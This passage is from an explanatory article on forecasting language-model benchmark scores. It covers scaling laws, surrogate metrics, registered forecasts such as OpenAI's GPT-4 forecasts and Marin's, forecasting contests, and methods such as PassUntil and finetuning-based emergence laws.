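The mean log does set a lower limit on the mean pass rate, because its exponential is the geometric mean of the pass rates, which can never exceed the ordinary mean. Here that limit is about 30%. But the upper limit is very loose when there are many problems. On 100 problems, a mean log of −1.20 could come from a 30% pass rate on every problem, or from solving 99 of them every time and the last with probability e^(−120), which gives a mean pass rate of 99%.

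The mean log pass rate gives hard problems a lot of weight. Raising one problem's pass rate from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much to the mean as raising it from 0.1 to 1, even though the first gain is only 0.009 and the second is 0.9. This sensitivity to early progress makes the measure useful as a surrogate, but it also means the measure can rise a lot without users noticing any improvement.

Forecasters fit a curve from the average of the smooth measure to the average score, as Meta did with the average log-likelihood. This works if the spread across problems varies with the average in the new model as it did in the old ones. A developer who adds training data on the hardest problems, for example, could change the spread and put the new model off the curve. Reporting the forecast for easy and hard problems separately would reveal some of these changes.

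### Choosing the horizontal axis of the second step

In 2025, Lourie and colleagues tested the link between surrogate and score on many more tasks and found that only 18 of 46 (39%) improve smoothly and predictably as loss falls. Their standard was strict, requiring a curve to lie close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted tasks that rise along a steep S-curve as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, although an S-curve is the usual choice for the second step. Some of the other 28 tasks may therefore be predictable once their scores have started to rise. All 46 curves come from existing results, so the 39% is the share of tasks that met the standard when all points were used in the fit.

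They also found, more worryingly for forecasters, that changing the general text used to measure loss can reverse a trend. They plotted scores on CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, against loss for models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages. Both plots used the same models and CoQA scores, and differed only in the loss on the horizontal axis.

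Whether a trend is visible can also depend on the range of losses the models cover. BoolQ scores showed a trend in one group's models but not in another's, which covered a narrower range. Lourie and colleagues conclude that investigators have to verify a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. Meta used the loss on the task's own answers, which avoids having to choose a general text but doesn't avoid the other problems.

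### Leaving out the surrogate

If each step adds error, a forecaster might do better with only one. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a paper from Apple, predict accuracy directly from compute with the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α take different values for each benchmark. This is a straight line on the log(−log) scale, the one that gave the right forecast in the five-model example. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. With four options, 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.20.

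Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The researchers had settled on the formula after noticing in early exploration that it roughly straightened their data.

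In a separate comparison, two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the simple direct formula. A more flexible direct curve with a bend in it fitted the smaller runs better than the simple formula did (R² of 0.993 against 0.986), but its forecasts were worse, with an error of 2.0 points.

Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite about the number of steps. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points. The results probably differ because the test conditions did. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated over a short distance from models that already performed well enough to show a trend in accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated over distances of 80 and 200 from much smaller models, whose accuracy was less informative, so using the surrogate improved the prediction despite its extra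 error.

The Apple team also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because lower scores varied more and disturbed the fit. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to extend a visible trend, but it removes the flat stretch that led researchers to call abilities emergent. The small errors are good evidence that accuracy is predictable once it is rising, but not that anyone could have predicted when the rise would start. Krajewski and colleagues warn that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs from task to task.

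### Richer surrogates

Other researchers keep the surrogate but replace the single average with more detailed information. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on 144 public training runs to forecast the accuracy of language models. Its inputs are a model's accuracies so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text.

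For each held-out run, the network took the first 20% as input and predicted the accuracies over the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve that maps average loss to accuracy. Since a run's compute grows in proportion to the tokens it has processed, the longest forecasts extend to five times the compute of the last observed point. This is a held-out test because the runs were already public, but like a backtest, it uses only earlier scores from each run to predict later ones.

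Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true loss at every point it had to predict, so the whole 3.56-point error comes from the second step. On MMLU, the S-curve's error was 3.6 points, so even knowing the true loss barely improved on always guessing the average accuracy from the training runs, which gave an error of 3.9. The S-curve was also about four times as inaccurate on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, which is a reason for caution about fits that combine families, as Meta's did.

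Most of the network's advantage over the S-curve came from each run's own early accuracies, which the S-curve was not given. A version of the network given only those accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the last 10%. Early accuracies help only if the score has started to move. The comparison therefore does not show that token probabilities are a much better surrogate than average loss. The network's 80% intervals were well calibrated, containing 77.6% of outcomes.

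*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) bases its surrogates on how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. One measure is how often the next token is among the model's top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible surrogates. The idea is that a model may recognise the right steps before it can produce them.

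With 80 candidates, some will follow any curve by chance, so the selection rule matters. The researchers fitted each surrogate to the first half of the early checkpoints, chose the one that best predicted the second half, and then refitted it to all the early checkpoints, so the final result did not influence the selection. They did not test how much their choice of split affected the outcome.

They applied the method to the public checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-3-7B, fitting curves up to step 80,000 and predicting accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps. Over ten benchmarks, the method's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene, all three curves fit the early checkpoints with an R² above 0.9, but the surrogate's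 forecast was off by 0.3 points and the loss-based forecast by 9.4.

The results on individual benchmarks were more even than the averages suggest. The surrogate was best on five of the ten, but on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right. This test also used held-out data, but only one final checkpoint of one model, and it concerned progress during training rather than the step from small models to a larger one. The ten benchmarks are ordinary multiple-choice tests. The researchers did not try to forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning problems for which they recommend such surrogates, where early scores are often too low to show any trend.

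A newer test, in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), does extrapolate from small models to a larger one, using a method that builds on Llama 3's. The researchers fitted curves to models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, then trained a model with eight times the largest fitted compute. Its log-likelihood on the answers and its score on CORE, a composite of many tasks, both fell on the predicted curves. Training the larger model after fitting the curves removes one way for hindsight to affect the prediction, but the researchers published the prediction and the outcome together, so outsiders cannot check that they fixed every choice beforehand.

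## Forecasts registered before the result was known

OpenAI made two forecasts about GPT-4 before it finished training the model, and both were close. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made them because a run of that size is too large for extensive tuning, so it needed training methods that behave predictably from small models to large ones.

OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. Shortly after the training run began, it fitted a power law with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using no partial results from the run. The curve predicted the final loss accurately. OpenAI's second forecast was more ambitious because it concerned a skill.

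### GPT-4's coding forecast

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. OpenAI found that the pass rates of its smaller models roughly followed

−(mean log pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. If every problem had the same pass rate, this would be a straight line on the log(−log s) scale. Krajewski and colleagues later fitted the same formula to benchmark accuracy.

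As an invented example, suppose the left side of the formula is 3 for a model with a thousandth of the target's compute, and k is 0.15. Multiplying compute by 1,000 divides the left side by 2.8, to 1.06, so the geometric mean of the pass rates rises from 5% to 35%. The forecast would be 27% if k were 0.12 and 42% if it were 0.18, so a small error in k changes a forecast this far out substantially. OpenAI extrapolated at least that far, since the models it used for the fit had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

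The mean log pass rate is a rescaled metric that few people would choose to describe how well a model programs. OpenAI settled on the formula after looking at its smaller models, so the rescaling was post hoc for those models but not for GPT-4. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 forecast before training ended, using only information from before the run, and a wrong formula or slope would have shown up as an error.

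OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well the smaller models did on them. It published a chart for one bucket, the third easiest, where GPT-4's result lies very close to the curve. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. It gives no error figures for these five, so readers can check only the forecast shown in the chart.

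OpenAI does not explain the miss on the easiest problems. One possible cause is that the formula, unlike the one for loss, has no floor, so it implies that every pass rate approaches 100%. Suppose the formula predicts a value of 0.02 for a bucket of 25 easy problems, a pass rate of about 98%. If one problem has an ambiguous description and GPT-4 solves it only half the time, that problem alone adds 0.028 and more than doubles the total. The sorting could also have contributed, since some problems probably landed in the easiest bucket because the smaller models happened to do unusually well on them, and a larger model might not.

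Outsiders have to take the registration on trust because OpenAI's account includes no dated copy of the forecast. The company also did not disclose GPT-4's training compute. The chart sets it to 1 and shows the other models as fractions of it. OpenAI's forecast is still stronger evidence than Meta's forecast for Llama 3, because OpenAI states when it made the forecast and reports a bucket where the forecast failed.

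### What the exclusions mean for emergence

Because zero has no logarithm, OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore did not test whether anyone could predict an emergent ability, which smaller models lack by definition.

However, many of the remaining problems could have looked impossible on an ordinary test. A model with a pass rate of one in a thousand will almost always fail if it gets a single attempt, and it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's forecast therefore supports the argument from resolution. A large model's performance may be predictable if repeated sampling can detect the small models' low success rates, even when a coarser test would score those models at zero.

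OpenAI hypothesised that the same power law holds for every HumanEval problem. It left out 15 problems, or 9% of the benchmark, which would have been the most informative test of that hypothesis.

The forecast also did not cover GPT-4's headline HumanEval score of 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. Predicting that score would have required including the 15 missing problems and using a second curve to convert the mean log pass rate to the ordinary average pass rate.

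### A trend that reversed

OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that remained hard to predict, taken from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision.

Each prompt starts with ten solved examples. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reproduces one in which a man has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900, and the answer is that he decided wrongly. In all ten examples the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so the right answer can be found from the outcome alone. In the final question the outcome conflicts with the odds, for example because a bad bet pays off, and the right answer follows the odds.

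Accuracy fell with size among OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-4 did well. Google's PaLM had already shown a similar reversal. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives these scores for four sizes of PaLM, each roughly eight times as large as the last:

| Parameters | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |

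Guessing would give 50%, so the 8-billion model was wrong far more often than chance, presumably because it had learned to follow the outcome. A straight line through the first three scores predicts 35% for the largest model, 53 points below its actual score. Rescaling the score does not help, because it cannot remove the dip.

The PaLM result, which came out four months before GPT-4, gave good reason to expect a reversal in other large models, but the size at which it would happen was harder to predict. *Inverse Scaling* found a strong downward trend in DeepMind's and Anthropic's models and only some signs of a turn in two other series. OpenAI does not report registering a forecast for this task, so Hindsight Neglect is evidence that a simple extrapolation would have failed, but it is not an example of a failed forecast.

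*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested the later models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on the task and varied how long they reasoned. Most scored almost perfectly at every length.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

OpenAI could train its own series of small models, which most researchers can't afford to do. Ruan and colleagues used public models instead. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and looked for a few numbers that would summarise those scores.

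Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that vary most between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first accounted for nearly 80%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Within a model family, the first combination rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute.

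The score on a new task then follows from the three combinations, S₁ to S₃, through a logit:

logit(score) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Ruan and colleagues fitted the weights to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. They then tested the result on the 30 stronger models. They calculated the combinations from the weaker models only, so that the test scores could not influence them.

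Four of the tasks came from BIG-Bench and were on Wei's list of emergent abilities. The table shows the typical error on the stronger models, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the square root of the mean squared error given in the May 2024 version of the paper.

| Task | Predicted from other benchmarks | Predicted from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Questions in Persian | 0.05 | 0.10 |
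| Three-digit subtraction | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 0.11 | 0.33 |

An error of 5 percentage points is small for tasks whose scores were supposed to be unpredictable. Errors of 11 to 13 points on arithmetic are less impressive, though still far smaller than those of predictions from compute. But the comparison favours predictions from other benchmarks, because benchmarks measure the finished model and so reflect its training data and methods. The same amount of compute can produce different performance in different model families.

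The method did less well on converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, the task on which Wei had found a kink in the loss. The forecast matched the general rise but not its shape. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their standard benchmarks covers this skill.

### Checking the formulas on newer models

The 30 stronger models were public when the researchers designed the method, so this was a held-out test. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to apply them, without refitting, to models released later. The formula for questions in Persian is

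logit(score) = 2.08 × MMLU + 1.06 × ARC Challenge + 1.13 × HellaSwag + 0.53 × Winogrande + 0.36 × TruthfulQA + 2.89 × GSM8K + 0.66 × XWinograd + 1.55 × HumanEval − 7.98

with every score between 0 and 1. Take an invented model that scores 0.80, 0.70, 0.88, 0.85, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50, in that order. The right side comes to −0.30, and the forecast is 0.43. If the model scored 0.60 on GSM8K instead of 0.80, the forecast would drop to 0.29. Anyone can repeat this calculation for a new model, and nobody has any choices left to make, which is what a registration should achieve.

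By 1 September 2024 the researchers had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas extrapolated well to these models on the four emergent tasks. With the newer models added to the charts, the typical test errors were 0.06 for both language tasks, 0.11 for subtraction and 0.10 for multiplication. The small changes since May are hard to interpret because the charts don't give a separate error for the newer models and the researchers also fixed a minor problem in their results during that time.

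A second registered check covered GSM8K with and without step-by-step reasoning. The forecasts were reasonable with step-by-step reasoning and somewhat off without it, though still better than forecasts based on compute. Ruan and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They fitted new curves and chose new compute cutoffs for these, so the results are another held-out test.

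The September check is good evidence that the researchers had not just adjusted their method until it worked on the 30 models they could see. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the original jumps, because the rise was already visible in the stronger models by May 2024. The newer models mostly tested whether the same curves hold for other model families.

Ruan and colleagues adjusted the earlier arithmetic test after seeing how its first version turned out. With the default cutoff, many of the fitted models were already nearly perfect at arithmetic, which made the forecast trivial. They therefore reduced the cutoff to a quarter of the default and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used for prediction. Both changes made the test harder, so they don't suggest that the researchers were looking for a flattering result, but the arithmetic errors depend on these choices made in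 hindsight. The registered check doesn't have this problem, because the cutoff was already fixed by May.

More importantly, the method can't predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, because it needs the model's scores on the other benchmarks. It can predict how Llama 3.1 will do on Persian questions only once someone has measured its MMLU and GSM8K scores. In principle, a developer could first predict the three combinations from compute, using earlier models of the same family, but that is less reliable with so few models. When Ruan and colleagues made forecasts from the compute of a single family, they typically needed at least five models, and for each of the two families they tried, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

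### An outsider's forecast for GPT-4

People outside the laboratories usually forecast the published score, so their forecasts cannot be rescaled afterward. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, the post *GPT-4 Predictions* forecast a score of 79.4% on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

The forecaster guessed GPT-4's training compute, used a scaling law to convert that into a loss, and then used a straight line fitted to earlier models to convert the loss into an MMLU score. The compute guess was 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and later estimates were about four times higher. Some of the 7-point error may therefore come from the compute guess and some from the scaling law and the fitted line, but the final score isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. OpenAI knew how much compute it was going to use, which gave it a large advantage over outside forecasters.

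The forecaster put the error at 8.1% of the true score and called that fairly accurate. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that the forecast implied 20.6% wrong answers when GPT-4 got only 13.6% wrong, so it overestimated the number of errors by about half. Both calculations are right, but the second is more informative when scores are near the maximum, because a few points can then be most of what is left to gain.

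Skill depends just as much on the baseline. It is 0.97 against a forecast that the score would stay at GPT-3's 43.9%. But the best published score was already 75.2%, from a version of PaLM with extra training, and against that baseline the skill is only 0.61. The forecaster knew both scores, and the harder baseline is fairer because many people expected the model to set a record.

GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so its score could already have existed when the post appeared. The forecast still counts as registered because the score was not public. But people were also forecasting MMLU in other contests at about the same time, and one participant later said they had skipped that question after learning GPT-4's result many months before the public did. A registered forecast is therefore more convincing if the forecasters also state who had access to the model.

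### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a more systematic set of forecasts in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published score on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH is a collection of problems from school mathematics contests that require a written answer. Each question carried a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters had to give a probability distribution as well as a single number, so their confidence could be checked too.

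Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first round with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score in mid-2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

Both results fell in the far tail of the forecasters' distributions. Even for June 2025, they expected only a little over 50% on MATH, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. The record reached that score three years early. Relative to a forecast of no change, their skill was 0.79 on MMLU and 0.25 on MATH, so they correctly predicted that scores would rise but badly underestimated how fast. They did better on the two other benchmarks, which tested image recognition under deliberate interference and the understanding of short videos.

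Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but probably doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The 50.3% result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

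Google published the MATH score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The score came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Unlike OpenAI and Ruan and colleagues, the forecasters in the contest had to guess what someone would build, how much compute and specialised data they would use, and when they would publish. A scaling curve can predict a score only once those things are known. The forecasters' error on MATH is therefore strong evidence that the best score at a future date was hard to predict, but weaker evidence about whether Google could have predicted Minerva's score from smaller versions of the model.

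### The second year

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, publishing them with his reasoning in July 2022. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Two results near the middle are a good sign, but distributions that were much too wide would tend to produce the same pattern, and Steinhardt warns that two questions are very few.

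He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened, and their effects were plausibly the size he had expected. He had forgotten that larger models usually come with more training data, and that the next record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva. This check is useful because errors can cancel out, as they did in the forecast for BoolQ.

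Hypermind's forecasters did worse than Steinhardt on MMLU with similar information. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low, because combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. The result was again far outside Hypermind's distribution. But on MATH, Hypermind's distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than Steinhardt on the two questions together.

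In another tournament, experienced general forecasters initially gave a 95th percentile of 55% for the record MATH score in 2024. The record passed 55% in 2023. Many of these forecasters had apparently not yet heard of Minerva when they made their first forecasts. AI experts gave higher forecasts from the start, although some may have known about Minerva sooner.

The contest rules also mattered. Soon after the second round closed, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3% on MATH. A commenter argued that this should count because the text of the Metaculus question did not forbid it. The reply was that a clarification from early 2022 had excluded calculators, since a short script can solve many contest problems by trying every possibility. To keep a metric fixed, the forecaster therefore has to specify which tools the model may use as well as keep the questions unchanged.

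### Registered forecasts since 2025

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large runs, and hoped others would do the same. Marin, a team that develops language models in the open, registered forecasts in 2026 for a series of models called Delphi. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a registered forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOP to train. The extrapolation distance was 300.

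The exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found implies that loss falls by about 25% when compute grows 300-fold, so an error of 0.2% is tiny compared with the predicted change. Marin has also released the smaller models, the training recipe and the data behind its charts, so outsiders can redo the fit, which they can't do for GPT-4.

Marin used the same runs to forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Because scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, it used a two-step method like Meta's for Llama 3, with the S-curve fitted to models from other developers. These forecasts would be the closest successors to OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, but Marin published neither the predicted nor the actual scores in its description of Delphi, and the success it did report was for loss.

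Marin registered another loss forecast in spring 2026, for a model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them per token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast as 2.252, and the model reportedly achieved a lower loss. Although a lower loss is good for the developer, it is still a forecasting error, and its seriousness depends on the size of the gap.

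Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, assesses forecasts that AI Digest collected in a survey. Like Steinhardt's contest, such a survey tests people's judgement about the whole field, including what developers will decide to build. Marin's forecasts instead test a curve for a model whose size, data and compute are already settled.

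## Forecasting a jump from models that still score near chance

Most of the accurate score forecasts so far started from models that had already begun to improve. OpenAI left out the coding problems that its smaller models never solved, and Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored within 5 percentage points of chance. Advance warning of an emergent ability has to come from models that still score at or near chance.

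Scores near chance contain very little information. Let s be the fraction of the rise from chance to ceiling that a model has completed, and suppose the odds s / (1 − s) grow twentyfold with each tenfold increase in compute. On a four-option test, a model that needs 100 times its compute to get halfway from chance to ceiling would score 25.2%, and a model that needs 10,000 times its compute would score 25.0%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. A forecaster would need more than 200,000 questions to tell the two models apart with reasonable confidence, even if they already knew the exact shape of the curve.

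The forecaster therefore needs information beyond near-chance scores. Researchers have tried measuring tiny success rates directly, finetuning weak models on the task, and separating easy questions from hard ones.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

The problem is much easier when guessing never works. The two models in the example would then succeed 0.25% and 0.0006% of the time, and 2,000 attempts would produce about five successes from the first and almost certainly none from the second. Schaeffer and colleagues relied on this when they enlarged GPT-3's arithmetic tests. In 2023, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* introduced PassUntil, which makes more attempts at each question instead of adding questions.

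For each question, the model generates answers until r of them are right. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after at most 100,000 attempts, or 10,000 on HumanEval.

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the success rate that makes the observed number of attempts most probable, but it is too high on average. If r is 1 and the true rate is 0.1%, the average estimate is about 0.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. If r is 2, the average estimate for rare successes is about twice the true rate. The relative error is larger for weaker models, so the estimate makes progress look slower than it is. The estimate (r − 1) / (K − 1) is unbiased but requires r to be at least 2.

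The formula for extrapolating these rates comes from the scaling law for loss. Suppose that the loss on token i of the right answer falls with model size N as cᵢ / N^α, with no floor because a strong enough model would be certain of the token. The model then gives that token a probability of exp(−cᵢ / N^α). Multiplying over all the tokens gives the success rate:

PU = exp(−c / N^α)

Here PU is the PassUntil score and c is the sum of the cᵢ. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

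log(−log PU) = log c − α log N

The derivation assumes that one way of writing the right answer is much more probable than the others, and that the loss falls at the same rate on every token. These assumptions are only approximately true, but they give the researchers a reason to use the log(−log) scale besides its fit to the data.

The researchers trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and text. Each series had six models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters for the fit, and a 2.4-billion-parameter model whose performance was to be predicted. They first fitted one line to the average success rate, then a separate line for each question, because easy questions reach 100% while hard ones are still near zero.

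| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from one line | Forecast from separate lines | Relative error of separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% | 19% |

The error of 0.05% became the paper's headline result, but the other three rows suggest that it was partly luck. Finer resolution also accounts for only part of the low error. For problems that the small models almost never solved, the researchers forecast the loss on a reference answer and converted it into a success rate. The target had only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest fitted model. The researchers say they could make the forecast before training began, but they published it with the result,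 so for outsiders it is a held-out test.

The last two tasks are the better test of the idea. In Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, a model must name a film from a row of emojis. A model with a success rate of 0.26% would probably get none of the 41 questions right with one attempt at each. PassUntil measured a trend where an ordinary test would have shown zeros, but the target model was also at the bottom of the curve, so the forecast covered more of the flat part and did not reach the jump.

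Extending the line to the jump is riskier. For the success rate to rise from 0.26% to 50%, −log PU has to fall by a factor of 8.6. That requires a model about 1,300 times larger if α is 0.30, or about 470 times larger if α is 0.35. A small error in the slope therefore changes the predicted model size at the jump by a factor of almost three.

### When the line bends

The straight line did not fit the results on five of the eight BIG-Bench tasks with unusual rules, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On these five, log(−log PU) fell faster and faster as log N grew, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

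The proposed explanation is that a model contains several circuits, parts of the network that each solve the task in a different way. Each circuit follows its own straight line, and the model's success rate is that of the best one. In this invented example, the second circuit starts out far worse but improves faster:

| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log of success rate, first circuit | 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
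| −log of success rate, second circuit | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| Success rate of the better circuit | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.17% | 7.7% |

The first three success rates lie almost exactly on a log(−log) line, which predicts 0.3% for the fourth model, but the actual rate is about 24 times higher. More sampling would not have helped much, because at size 10 the second circuit succeeds only once in about nine million attempts.

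A curve with two circuits fit the five tasks with bent curves better than a straight line did, but it has twice as many free parameters. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* fits these tasks but does not forecast them, a limitation it acknowledges. The bent curves are therefore evidence that a smooth, finely measured success rate can still be hard to extrapolate.

PassUntil also requires a chance level of zero. On a four-option test, every model succeeds within a few attempts by guessing, and repeated sampling can't separate those successes from ones that reflect real knowledge.

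The number of attempts PassUntil needs is a further obstacle. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, a paper from ByteDance, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the required computation prohibitive. They also object that PassUntil forecasts the success of randomly sampled answers, which can differ from the score when a model always gives its most probable answer. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) considers how to use a limited number of samples, such as 10,000 in total, to forecast the share of problems a model solves within k attempts. It attributes the errors of earlier methods to statistical approximations that become inaccurate when samples are scarce.

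Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to repeated attempts on HumanEval. They modeled log(−log) of the pass rate as a function of log compute, log k (where k is the number of attempts) and the product of these two logs, because extra attempts helped larger models more. They fitted the formula to runs with less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and at most 32 attempts, and its average error on held-out data was 2.8 percentage points.

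### Finetuning weak models on the task

Finetuning trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that finetuning makes performance start to rise in weaker models, and that more finetuning data shifts this starting point to still weaker ones. They used this pattern to forecast when models would start to succeed with only a few solved examples in the prompt and no finetuning.

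They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss L falls below a threshold E, after which it rises in a straight line:

score(L) = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score on the flat part and A is the steepness of the rise. The threshold depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues call this second formula an emergence law. They finetune many weak models on different amounts of data, fit both formulas together, and then set D to the number of examples in the prompt. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so treating it as finetuning on a handful of examples is an assumption, but the forecasts changed little when they used a somewhat different value for D.

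The test used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 3-billion model stayed near chance on four benchmarks, while the two larger models rose above chance before the end of training. The researchers fitted the emergence law to the 3-billion checkpoints and compared the resulting threshold with the one from a fit to all three sizes. A forecast succeeded if the two thresholds differed by less than 0.1 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. With all the 3-billion checkpoints in the fit, the method succeeded on every benchmark.

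They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could still succeed. The middle column shows how far ahead they could forecast, as a ratio of compute. The last column converts that ratio into a difference in loss, using Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and a starting loss of 2.0.

| Benchmark | Reach | Approximate difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute | 0.14 nats |
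| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 0.13 nats |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 0.08 nats |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 0.06 nats |

The conversion is rough because the exponent varies between model families, but it gives the results a baseline. A forecaster who always predicted that the rise would begin immediately after the last fitted checkpoint would be off by about the amount in the last column. That error would be small enough to pass the 0.1-nat rule on CoLA and CommonsenseQA but slightly too large on MMLU and GSM8K. The evidence that finetuning adds information is therefore stronger for MMLU and GSM8K, which have the longer reach.

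On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the reach of 3.9 is measured from the earlier success. Three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints also turned out to be slightly past the threshold. Nobody could have recognised this without the larger models, because the three checkpoints scored under 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6%.

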